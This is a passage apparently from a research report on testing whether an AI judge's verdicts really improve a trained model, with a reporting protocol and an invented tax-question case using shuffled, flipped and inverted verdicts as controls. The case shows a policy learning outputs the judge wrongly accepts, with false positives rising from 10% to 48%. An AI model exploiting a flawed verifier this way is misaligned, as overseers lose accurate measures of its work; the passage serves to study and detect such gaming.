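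This design directly measures what the overseer contributes, but it requires an environment that researchers can restore exactly and a reliable way to recognise success. Outside a simulation, the outcome may arrive years later or depend on many other things. Canale and Soulis did not train agents on the supervisors' judgements, and their agents made mistakes but did not try to deceive anyone. The equivalent test for a training signal would train some policies on the overseer's verdicts and others on shuffled verdicts, then compare their real results.

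### A reporting protocol

Gupta and Joshi found that studies rarely describe their verifiers in enough detail for others to reproduce the errors. They recommend that researchers report the following.

| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Verifier | Its exact version and settings, and separately the grader used for the final test |
| Verifier errors | False positive and false negative rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, the kind of error, and the results of deliberate attempts to fool a model-based verifier |
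| Training | A trusted reward alongside the training reward, final and best checkpoints, pass@k as well as pass@1, and variation between runs |
| Evaluation | More than one model family, random and format-only controls, tests newer than the model, a check for leaked questions, and results by problem and category |
| Training without labels | The accuracy of the rewards as well as that of the labels the model generates |
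| Data | Audited reference answers, and the verdicts and code themselves |

Most of these items concern premises 1 and 2, and a researcher with an answer key can supply nearly all of them. The error rates on the policy's own outputs are the most relevant to premise 3 and the hardest to obtain without a key. The protocol does not cover sandwiching or the step to questions nobody can answer.

### An invented case from start to finish

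A company trains a model to answer questions about tax rules, using an AI judge that accepts or rejects each answer. On 1,000 new questions with reference answers from tax lawyers, accuracy rises from 58% to 70%. Premise 1 is well supported here. Chance in the choice of questions could account for at most about 4 of the 12 points. The lawyers wrote the questions after the base model's release, so leaked questions can't explain the gain. A flexible grader compares the model's answers with the lawyers' answers, so the judge's own mistakes can't explain it either.

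The company then trains the same base model four times with each of several other signals. Runs with the same signal differ by a point or two.

| Training signal | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts | +12 points |
| Verdicts with a quarter flipped at random | +9 points |
| Verdicts with half flipped at random | +3 points |
| Verdicts shuffled among the answers to each question | +3 points |
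| Reward for format only | +4 points |
| Inverted verdicts | −15 points |

About 8 of the 12 points therefore depend on which answers the judge accepted. On a base model from another developer, training on the judge's verdicts adds 9 points, while training on shuffled verdicts adds nothing. Premise 2 holds for most of the gain.

For premise 3, the lawyers check 300 accepted and 300 rejected answers from before training, and 300 of each from after it, without seeing the judge's verdicts. To test their checks, a colleague has mixed in 40 answers with planted errors, and the lawyers catch 38 of them.

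| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all answers that the judge accepts | 56% | 82% |
| Wrong answers among 300 accepted | 24 | 54 |
| Correct answers among 300 rejected | 30 | 30 |
| Estimated share of correct answers | 56% | 69% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 48% |
| False negative rate | 8% | 3% |

After training, the judge accepts 8,200 of every 10,000 answers, and 18% of those (1,476) are wrong. It rejects the other 1,800, and 90% of those (1,620) are wrong. It therefore accepts 48% of the wrong answers (1,476 of 3,096). By the judge's count, the policy improved by 26 points, twice as much as the lawyers found.

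Most of the mistakes are on questions that require combining several tax rules. Of the 300 accepted answers from after training, 60 are to such questions, and 45 of those are wrong, compared with 9 of the other 240. Test accuracy rose from 65% to 81% on single-rule questions but went from 30% to 26% on the 200 questions that combine rules, a change that could be due to chance. A second judge from another provider accepts 41 of the 54 wrong answers, so requiring both judges to agree would have stopped fewer than a quarter of them.

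The company can claim that the model got much better at single-rule questions and that the judge's verdicts caused most of the improvement. It can also claim that the single-rule answers the judge accepts from this policy are probably wrong no more than about 6.5% of the time, or slightly more after allowing for errors the lawyers missed. It cannot claim that the judge is reliable on questions that combine rules, even though a training run that used the judge raised accuracy by 12 points. If the company trains for longer, it will need a new audit before repeating even the claim about single-rule questions, because the false positive rate rose from 10% to 48% in one run.
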